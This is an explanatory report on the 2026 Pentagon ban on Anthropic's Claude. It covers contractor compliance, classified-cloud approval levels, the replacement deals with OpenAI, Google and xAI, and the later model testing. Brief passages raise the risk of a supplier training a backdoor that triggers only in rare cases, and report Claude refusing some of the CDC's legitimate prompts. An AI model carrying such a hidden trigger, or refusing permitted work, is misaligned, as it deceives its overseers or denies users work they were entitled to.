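Claude is harder for a company to find in other companies' products than in a subscription bought directly from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, Microsoft kept Claude available to customers other than the department in M365, its office software, and in GitHub, where programmers store and write code. Google continued to offer it through its Vertex AI cloud service, and Amazon through Bedrock and GovCloud. A defense contractor's employees could be using Claude through any of these without their company having paid Anthropic.

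Suppose a small firm is building a program to sort maintenance reports for the laboratory. It licenses a search tool from another company, and that tool sends each question to a language model on Amazon's cloud. The firm pays the search company, which pays Amazon, so the firm cannot tell from its own records whether the model is Claude. It has to ask the search company, which may have to ask several suppliers of its own.

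Companies often did not know which AI tools their staff were using. National Law Review's *The Government’s Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026) notes that business units had often adopted these tools independently. Some people used Claude directly, and others used applications that relied on it. An inventory therefore had to cover proposal drafts, technical documents and data analysis as well as delivered software. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) had advised contractors in March to check developer tools and AI assistants from other vendors too.

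A hidden copy of Claude can be easy to remove once found. Many products offer Claude as one of several models, so an administrator may only have to turn it off or choose another. In those cases, the inventory could take longer than the removal.

Code that Claude helped write raises a different problem, because it may have no remaining connection to Anthropic to switch off. The laboratory's notice covered "products or services provided by Anthropic". A program that a contractor's staff wrote with Claude's help last year does not obviously fit that description, but the contractor could not be sure that its customer would agree. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" on products containing such work. Turner raised a similar problem with open-source code, which anyone may copy and reuse, saying that contractors might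 find it difficult to ensure that none of the code in their software came from Anthropic.

### Conflicting forms

Mayer Brown reported in mid-July that agencies, and even offices within one agency, were sending contractors requests with different deadlines and wording. Some forms only required contractors to check a box saying whether they used Anthropic's products on a contract. The firm had seen one form with wording so unclear that a company could arguably have checked either box.

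Other customers sent long questionnaires asking whether anything the company delivered ran on Claude, whether its suppliers used Claude, whether it planned to adopt Anthropic's products later, and how quickly it could remove them. Prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, often wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. On some of these, a subcontractor had to either certify, after a full audit of its systems and suppliers, that it had found no Anthropic products, or admit to using them and commit to removing them by a fixed date. A company with several customers might receive several different forms in the same week.

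Many of the questionnaires cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly give the government false information, so a careless answer could create legal trouble. Few small firms could honestly vouch for all their suppliers' suppliers. Mayer Brown advised contractors to say exactly which contracts and systems they had checked, and to certify only what they had verified. It also told them to record what a removal cost and how long it delayed the work, because those records might support a claim for more money or time.

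Lawyers disagreed about how urgently contractors needed to act. A court had blocked key parts of the restrictions, and on August 3, two days after the laboratory's inventories were due, National Law Review was still telling contractors to prepare in case they were "ultimately reinstated or modified". Almost three weeks earlier, Mayer Brown had warned that the other designation was in force and that agencies were acting on it. Mayer Brown's advice was safer, since the appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend that designation. On September 25, four days before the Pentagon's deadline, Reuters reported in Federal Times that the court had upheld it.

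## How does an AI model get permission to run on a classified network?

Before anyone could use a replacement for Claude on secret data, two officials had to agree. One works at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and approves the cloud service that offers the model. The other works for the command or agency that wants the model and accepts the risk of using it in a specific application. These approvals have often taken many months. But by mid-2025, well before the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, DISA had approved both a Microsoft service with OpenAI's models and a Google cloud with Gemini for secret data.

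DISA runs much of the department's network infrastructure and writes security rules for it. In January 2025, it published two guides to cloud services. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is for the companies that sell the services, and the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) is for "mission owners", the program managers responsible for a military application. Neither guide covers information classified above secret.

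### Impact Levels, and what "7" means

The mission owner first works out how sensitive an application's information is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, corrupted it or made it unavailable. These two judgments determine the application's Impact Level, and the application must run on a cloud approved for that level.

DISA defines four levels. Level 2 covers public information and some other unclassified information of low sensitivity. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires officials to protect. Level 5 covers such information when it needs stronger protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. The numbers have gaps because DISA merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

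Neither guide includes a Level 7. But the War Department announced on May 1, 2026, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that eight companies would deploy their technology at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, but Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote that both levels went up to secret.

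Breaking Defense is probably right, because Level 6 already covers everything up to secret and a higher level for the same data would be pointless. "Level 7" is most likely shorthand for top secret networks. An older DISA guide had a section titled "Beyond Level 6" on clouds for information above secret. DISA deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

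According to DISA's current guide, the intelligence agencies offer approved clouds for data above secret. Those clouds follow different rules, so the steps below apply to secret data.

### Approving the cloud

A company that wants to host secret data has to build a separate cloud for it. The design may closely copy the company's commercial cloud, but DISA requires all of the infrastructure to be dedicated to government use. Users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the department's network for secret information. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes one such cloud, Azure Government Secret, as three regions more than 500 miles apart, run by American citizens with security clearances.

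DISA's approval of such a cloud is called a provisional authorization. A part of the department must first sponsor the company. An independent assessor then tests the cloud against a list of security controls. Each control is a single requirement, such as locking an administrator's account after three failed login attempts. Schellman, a firm that does these assessments, counts 618 controls for Level 6.

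DISA's staff review the assessor's report, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant permission. If the data center is off military premises, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must also clear the building, and it reviews the report jointly with DISA.

These rules create a circular problem for newcomers. A company cannot get Level 6 approval without a cleared building, and it cannot get the building cleared without a government contract for classified work. But the department's purchasing rules normally require a cloud company to have approval, or show that it can get it, before winning the contract. DISA acknowledges that a company without a cleared facility cannot meet that condition at Level 6.

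The rules let the department's chief information officer waive the requirement. They also let a company that builds a private cloud in a government facility get approval after winning the contract, as long as it does so before anyone uses the cloud.

### Approving the model service

DISA approves individual services rather than companies. Its approval of Microsoft's servers for secret data did not cover OpenAI's models running on them, so Microsoft had to get the model service approved as well. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists what Google's Level 6 approval covers. The April 2026 version includes Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash alongside components such as firewalls, databases and backups.

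A security assessment of this kind is meant to establish whether the service protects the data it handles. The department needs to test the model separately to find out, for example, whether it summarizes intelligence reports accurately.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard Anthropic's San Francisco lawsuit, cloud companies and the Pentagon ran security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behavior with set baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responded to the Pentagon's feedback.

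### Approving the application

Military offices may choose to use an approved model in an approved cloud, but an application that calls the model, as Maven does, also needs an authority to operate. An authorizing official in the command or agency grants that authority after reviewing DISA's evidence and considering what the application will do with the data.

Under a checklist published by STIG Viewer (2024), the reviewer of an application with secret data must confirm that DISA's catalog lists the cloud service at Level 6. Other checks cover things the cloud company does not control, such as user accounts and the application's settings. DISA also wants the mission owner, not the cloud company, to hold the encryption keys for stored data. If the department leaves that cloud, it can then destroy the keys itself, which makes the data unreadable.

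A cloud service needs DISA's approval even when it is part of a contractor's product. When Palantir replaces the model in Maven, for instance, any outside cloud service that supplies the new model needs a provisional authorization. The official responsible for Maven also has to be satisfied with the changed system.

An authorization signed by one part of the department normally applies only there. If an Army official approves an application, the Navy cannot start using it on that approval alone. But DISA and the chief information officer can designate a service for use across the whole department, so each office does not have to repeat the work.

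### Why companies already in the cloud have an advantage

An application inherits the control that requires locked data center doors from its cloud company, meaning that it relies on a check the cloud has already passed and doesn't need its own.

Suppose an application has to meet 100 controls. The cloud company has already met 60, such as guarding the building and destroying old disks. The model service has met another 15, such as keeping one customer's prompts separate from another's. That leaves 25 for the application's own team, including rules about who may log in. These numbers are invented, and in practice the cloud company and the application's owner share responsibility for some controls.

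Suppose the team has to replace the model. If the same cloud already offers another approved model, the 75 inherited controls are in place and the team only has to review whichever of its own 25 controls the change affects. If the cloud offers the new model but DISA has not approved it, someone has to check the 15 as well. If the new model's maker insists on using its own unapproved cloud, someone has to check all 75 before the application can rely on them.

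Reusing a cloud's approval is sensible, because inspecting the same building again for every application would waste time without making anything safer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes its provisional authorization as a "reusable certification" that shortens a customer's own approval. But this system gives a large advantage to the few companies with approved classified clouds. An AI company without one will usually have to sell through one of them, even if its model is excellent.

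Anthropic got Claude onto a classified network in 2024 by using Palantir's Level 6 environment. Claude did not receive authorization for Levels 4 and 5, which are for less sensitive data, until June 2025.

An application also inherits any remaining risks from the services it runs on. If a cloud loses its approval, services that depend on it may lose theirs too.

### Installing and updating the model

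A model consists mainly of very large files of numbers learned in training. A classified network has no internet connection, so staff generally have to carry these files across on storage devices or send them through a gateway that inspects them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only part in deployment was to supply the model to the department or its main contractor.

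Installing a model can be quick, but getting permission to run it is slower. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models and installing new ones was simple. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the magazine that software changes there could be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office took "months and months and months".

The checks continue once the model is running. The cloud company monitors its service, while the mission owner and a military cybersecurity team watch the application and its connection to the network. DISA reassesses clouds every year and can withdraw an approval. It also reviews any change in a cloud company's ownership and wants six months' notice, so that mission owners have time to move their data.

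A company can change the model behind a public website overnight, but each new model has to go through its own evaluation before anyone can install it on a classified network. The model there does not change unexpectedly, but users may have to wait for improvements that the public already has.

### The routes open to OpenAI, Google and xAI

By February 2026, several approvals for clouds that offered OpenAI's and Google's models were at least nine months old, so the two companies did not have to start from scratch.

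| Cloud | Model maker | Approved for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud | Google | Top secret | April 2024 |
| Azure Government | OpenAI | Levels 4 and 5 | September 2024 |
| Azure Government Top Secret | OpenAI | Top secret | January 2025 |
| Azure Government Secret | OpenAI | Level 6 | February 2025 |
| Google Distributed Cloud | Google | Level 6 | May 2025 |

OpenAI's models first reached classified networks through Microsoft, which sells them as part of its Azure cloud. Microsoft announced the top secret approval in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) gives the other Azure dates and names Palantir as an early adopter of the service in both classified clouds. Palantir therefore had a connection to OpenAI's models on classified networks about a year before it had to remove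 Claude.

Amazon provided another route. OpenAI said on March 17, 2026, that it had signed a deal to sell its models through Amazon's cloud for both classified and unclassified government work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026). Amazon had helped run Claude for Palantir's government customers, so the two companies already had experience running a language model together. But the OpenAI deal did not itself authorize the models for classified use, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon has publicly given a date on which DISA approved them in Amazon's secret cloud.

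Google built a cloud that can run without any connection to the internet or to Google's other systems. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that the intelligence agencies could use it for secret and top secret work, and the Defense Department for top secret work. Level 6 approval followed in May 2025 and also covered a portable version in a rugged case that can stay disconnected indefinitely. Gemini was by then available at both Level 6 and top secret, according to Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance*.

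Google's cloud had permission to hold the department's top secret data a year before it could hold the department's secret data. These are two separate approval processes, with different rules above secret, and a company can complete them in either order.

These dates also complicate the reports that Claude was the only language model available on the department's classified networks until early 2026, because OpenAI's and Google's models had permission to run on classified clouds long before then. The department had most likely made little use of them there, perhaps because no one had connected them to an important application and approved the result. The reports are more reliable about which model the military was known to be using than about which models it was allowed to use.

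Much less is publicly known about xAI. A defense official confirmed in February that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). In March, Claw Times, a minor site relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote that the department had "onboarded" Grok but was not yet using it for classified work. By June, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, had testified that Project Maven used it. Grok must have received some form of permission by then, but there is no reliable public account of when it did or whose cloud it ran in.

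The May 1 agreements do not settle this either. Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' products were "now approved" for Levels 6 and 7, but the department said only that the companies would provide resources to deploy their products there. It did not say when users would have them.

### How long approval takes

The department does not seem to publish a typical approval time for AI models, but Microsoft's OpenAI service took about a year, even though Microsoft already had approved clouds to host it. Microsoft said early in 2024 that it was submitting the service for approval at Levels 4 and 5, according to Neowin. DISA approved it at those levels by early September, and Level 6 approval took another five months.

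Companies can wait longer if they need a facility clearance as well as approval for a new service. The court in San Francisco found that Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its top secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects.

At that pace, a company that started in February 2026 without a cleared facility or an approved cloud could not have replaced Claude by September. The department's six-month deadline was realistic only because its main candidates could use clouds that were already approved.

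The department had also been trying to speed up the approval process. In spring 2025 Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, announced the Software Fast Track initiative, which was meant to replace some of the manual paperwork with automated reviews of software and its suppliers. That September the department introduced a new framework for managing cybersecurity risk, which called for more automation, continuous monitoring and acceptance of checks that another office had already made.

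Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 was more ambitious, calling for the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. It also directed officials to put the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

Thirty days is very little time to evaluate a model, move it to a classified network and approve the applications that use it. The target would be easier to meet for a new version of a model the department already runs, because most of the surrounding system would stay the same.

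It is hard to tell how much the reforms helped in 2026. Grok apparently went from an agreement to use in Maven within four months, which is fast compared with the earlier cases. But the department was also at war, had set itself a deadline, and had senior officials who badly wanted the new models. Any of these could have gotten an application reviewed sooner under the old rules. For OpenAI and Google, the approvals from 2024 and 2025 probably saved more time than the reforms did.

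### Who controls the model after installation

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic depended partly on what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. In a memo of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or back doors.

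Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do nothing to a model once it was running on the department's systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut this. A deployed Claude model does not learn from its users or change on its own. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts that the department gives it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department must then test and install in place of the old one.

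The government's position weakened as the case went on. At a March hearing, its lawyer conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, S&P Global reported, although an audit was still under way. In April, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks, according to Newsday. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect.

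That concession leaves some risks, because a supplier can influence a model before delivering it. Training determines which requests a model refuses, and copying its files to a classified network does not change that. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A commander who met a similar refusal on a classified network could not count on a quick fix.

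A supplier could also, in principle, train a model to behave badly only in rare circumstances. Testing the model before installation makes such behavior more likely to be caught but cannot rule it out, because no one can try every possible prompt. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this, and the same concern applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The supplier's strongest remaining power is its control over new models. The department could keep running an old copy of Claude for as long as it had the files and permission to use them, but only Anthropic could make a better version. A military that wants to stay current therefore depends on its supplier for new models, even if the supplier cannot access the system.

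The sworn evidence also describes Anthropic's arrangement, in which other companies ran the computers. Google makes Gemini and can also manage the cloud it runs in, so Google's staff may have access that Anthropic's staff never had. Encryption keys held by the department can protect stored data from the company hosting it, but whoever manages the servers can still turn them off.

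## Which companies replaced Anthropic, and on what terms?

Claude's main replacements came from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which agreed to do classified work between February and April 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, some of which mainly supply computing power rather than models. All eight accepted lawful use as the basic standard. OpenAI and Google also have written limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but those limits leave more to the Pentagon's judgment than Anthropic's would have.

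### xAI

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the break with Anthropic. While that dispute was still building, a senior administration official told Axios that one of Anthropic's rivals was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified the rival as xAI. The company had signed by February 23. Axios reported then that it was not clear whether Grok could fully replace Claude, or how long that would take.

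Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, early in 2026. The May list therefore names SpaceX, and the department calls the supplier of its unclassified version of Grok "Starshield AI". xAI, SpaceX and Starshield AI all refer to the supplier of the Grok models.

The text of xAI's agreement is not public. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote on X that the Pentagon's contracts cite existing legal authorities and include safety mechanisms that both sides accept. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he said that xAI and OpenAI had both taken the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". If he is right, xAI's contract does more than require that the government's use be lawful. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government,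 "We'll do whatever you want."

### OpenAI

On February 23, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". They reached one four days later, within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government contracting, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that they negotiated it in a few days.

OpenAI published part of the contract on February 28 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it had ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match the limits Anthropic had wanted.

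The contract's wording on surveillance was weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left the Pentagon free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers, which was Amodei's main worry.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the under secretary, to rework the contract. On March 2 OpenAI published an addition to it, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban also covers deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Altman admitted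 he had rushed the announcement and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Defense intelligence agencies had used Claude, so OpenAI would need such an agreement to take over all of Claude's work. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026), a surveillance expert, asks how the exclusion would work in a joint task force and whether an intelligence agency could have another office run a task for it. OpenAI's published terms do not settle either question.

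### Google

Google signed at 4 p.m. on April 27, according to a source in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract. The deal includes access through an API, which lets the department's software send requests to Google's models.

The known wording of Google's agreement with the Pentagon comes from The Information, a technology news site, and Reuters could not verify it. According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must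 help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If so, Google objected only to mass surveillance without enough oversight. Its public statements do not clear this up, because Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes the company using nearly the same phrase to describe its limits.

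Google still turns down some weapons work. In February it left a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. A company can refuse a project like that before it starts, but under a general contract for classified use, Google may never learn which projects use its model.

### The May 1 agreements

Reports differ on how many companies signed. The department's first announcement on May 1 listed seven, and Michael's office added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense. Martin and others gave the original seven. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), gives six because the paper separately counted Google's deal, which was already known.

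The companies supply different things. The table is based on descriptions in TechSpot and in eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*.

| Company | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models |
| Google | Gemini models, and a cloud to run them in |
| SpaceX | Grok models, from xAI |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron open models |
| Reflection | Open models, none of them released by May 1 |
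| Microsoft | Cloud hosting |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud hosting |
| Oracle | Cloud hosting |

TechSpot reported that NVIDIA's agreement centers on Nemotron, a family of AI models whose inner workings the department can inspect and modify, rather than on the chips the company is best known for.

Signing an agreement did not put a model into use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details. The department gave no prices. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the outlet received no reply to its request for more information, so it could not tell whether all eight had permission to run on classified networks.

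Reflection, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had no public model, and its spokeswoman called the agreement a "shared understanding" and "a first step". By contrast, OpenAI's and xAI's models reached Maven. When Michael discussed Maven's users in September, he mentioned ChatGPT and Grok, according to Vincent, but not Gemini.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon also has a general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, which people often confuse with its classified systems. The portal is for unclassified work and is approved for Impact Level 5. The Pentagon did not have to replace Claude there because the portal had never offered it. Officials had planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended those plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

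Gemini was the first model on the GenAI.mil portal, in December 2025. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join it (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and the department launched both ChatGPT and Grok there on August 31. Even for unclassified data, ChatGPT's launch came almost seven months after the announcement. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) attributes the delay to security testing.

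Some of the confusion about classified use comes from the War Department's own announcements. In its May 1 release on classified networks, the department wrote that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, which is its unclassified portal. On April 27, the day Google signed its classified agreement, the department said it was adding two newer Gemini models to the same portal, as Salcedo (2026) reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*. The portal had 1.7 million users by the end of August, according to MeriTalk.

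The "all lawful purposes" clause matters much less on GenAI.mil. One of Axios's sources said people there would use AI to make PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons.

### How the terms compare

Anthropic wanted two exceptions to lawful use. OpenAI and Google mention the same two subjects in their contracts, but in different words.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
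|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance, perhaps only if oversight is lacking |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
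| Safety filters | No access to the model after delivery | OpenAI keeps control | Google must help adjust them on request |

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Its best argument is that these guardrails don't depend on the contract's wording alone. OpenAI offers its models only through the cloud and controls the software that filters and monitors their use, which it calls a safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work with the government and help check how the models are used.

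The court record partly supports this argument, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce its own policy by technical means. If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, OpenAI could catch a violation that Anthropic would have missed.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only agreement does not provide. This rules out a drone that carries the model and has to work after losing its connection, but not obviously a weapon that receives its targets from a distant data center. To prevent that use, OpenAI has to rely on its filters and the contract.

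Tillipman makes the best counterargument, which is that Anthropic reportedly wanted flat prohibitions and the power to enforce them, while OpenAI's contract defines its limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. The weapons clause, for example, applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids nothing when none of these requires it. Amodei objected that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that objection applies whatever the department's policy is.

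OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not loosen a limit by changing a rule. The published wording gives the weapons directive's date, January 25, 2023, but no date for the version of each surveillance law that applies. Congress has amended some of those laws many times. The full contract might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

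The March addition on surveillance is an improvement because it covers purchased data, but Laperruque is concerned about the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". U.S. Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were Americans, the military got sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. The government has also long held that searching data it already has does not count as surveillance, so a ban on surveillance may not cover the searches that worried Amodei.

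It is also unclear what OpenAI could do about a violation. The company says it could end the contract, but Tillipman notes that disputes with the government usually take months or years, and that by the time a company cancels, the misuse has already happened. Canceling might not even stop the military from using the model. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

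That makes the safety stack OpenAI's most useful protection, since it can block a request before any harm occurs. But the Pentagon has a strong reason to want it weakened. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", citing records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Altman told employees he hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". The published terms do not establish whether OpenAI's control or the Pentagon's right to lawful use comes first if the filters block something lawful.

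Tillipman points out that when the military uses a model through an integrator, as it does in Maven, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the AI company may govern the model's use. The terms that OpenAI published for its direct agreement might not all apply in that case.

On balance, the limits differ in substance, mainly in who gets to interpret them. This helps explain why the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what looked like the restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic, which had puzzled Laperruque. A Pentagon official gave Axios another explanation, saying the new surveillance wording proved the fight "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and that Anthropic had "personal vendettas". But the official's first point also fits Tillipman's account, because the Pentagon could accept a limit on surveillance as long as a company did not enforce it.

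Google's terms look even weaker than OpenAI's. In Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that OpenAI seemed to have obtained a contractual guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance and that Google had not. He also reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He cautions that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that other parts could undermine its assurances.

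Google's position has some merit. The clause denying it a veto over operations is close to what Amodei accepted when he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military. Google could also see what had happened to Anthropic after it refused.

### Objections from employees

On the day Google signed, more than 600 of its employees sent a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the contract. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that they wanted the company to turn down all classified work, because the people who build the models would have no way of knowing how the military used them. Better contract wording could not have met that objection, since the work would still be secret.

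Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, did object to the wording. He said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, which he described as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone. That researcher was more worried about the precedent, because the terms would be hard to tighten later, when the models are more capable.

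In May some of DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognize two unions. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98 percent of members of one of the unions had backed the bid, although DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The staff seeking recognition wanted an independent ethics body, the right to refuse work on moral grounds, and the return of Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had dropped in February 2025.

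In early March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who managed hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the agreement. She supported a role for AI in national security but thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had needed more deliberation, according to Oreskovic (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

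OpenAI changed its contract within days of the public backlash. Google is not known to have changed anything, and it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the U.S. military. The 2018 protest over Project Maven had succeeded, but current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened their bargaining power. Rival companies had also accepted similar terms by then, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI out of the Pentagon's classified work.

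### Why the Pentagon wanted several suppliers

Michael explained the policy when he discussed the May agreements on CNBC. He said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that this partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". The department had therefore looked for what he called "diversity of supply", including both open and proprietary models.

The first reason does not depend on the dispute because, as he said in September, the leading model can change every month or even every week. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, called the expansion "long overdue". She told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models learn faster that AI systems differ and make mistakes, which may reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

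The second reason is bargaining power. A sole supplier can threaten to leave, but if the Pentagon has several suppliers that all accept lawful use, it can replace any company that asks for a stricter limit, and each company knows this. More vendors therefore protect the military against losing a model, but they don't restore a vendor's ability to set limits and probably weaken it. Altman's remark about xAI shows that he already felt this pressure.

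Open models would take the policy further. Once the department has such a model's files, it can modify the model, including how it refuses requests. The developer could then no longer control filters or withdraw the service.

OpenAI tried to keep competition from weakening restrictions by asking the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had given OpenAI. This could have made OpenAI's restrictions a shared minimum, but Google's contract two months later appears to have been more permissive.

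Supporters of the Pentagon can fairly reply that private companies should not be setting these limits. Tillipman partly agrees, arguing that Congress and the courts should answer questions about surveillance and lethal force, and that a purchasing contract is a poor substitute. In late April, however, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such rules for military AI.

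## How did the Pentagon compare the replacement models?

In the only publicly known comparison, 25 experienced users tried models from OpenAI, Google and possibly xAI. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had released no scores or rankings from this test. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in September that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models, but he gave no figures. Nothing released so far shows which model makes the fewest mistakes.

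### The 25-user test

A senior defense official described the test to Bloomberg in May, in a report that The Star carried. The test began at the start of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and before the department sent its first removal memo. The participants were "power users", the Pentagon's term for operators who already use its AI tools heavily. About five came from each of five theater commands, which run U.S. operations in different parts of the world.

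The test was run on a platform separate from Maven to find out which models best supported military operations. The official said it included models from OpenAI and Google, and a June report also listed xAI's.

According to the official, the models answered the same prompt differently, and adjusting the prompt for each model helped get better results. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, but they were less resistant to trying other models than the department had feared. The official would not share metrics or interim rankings, but said the Pentagon might publish its final evaluation.

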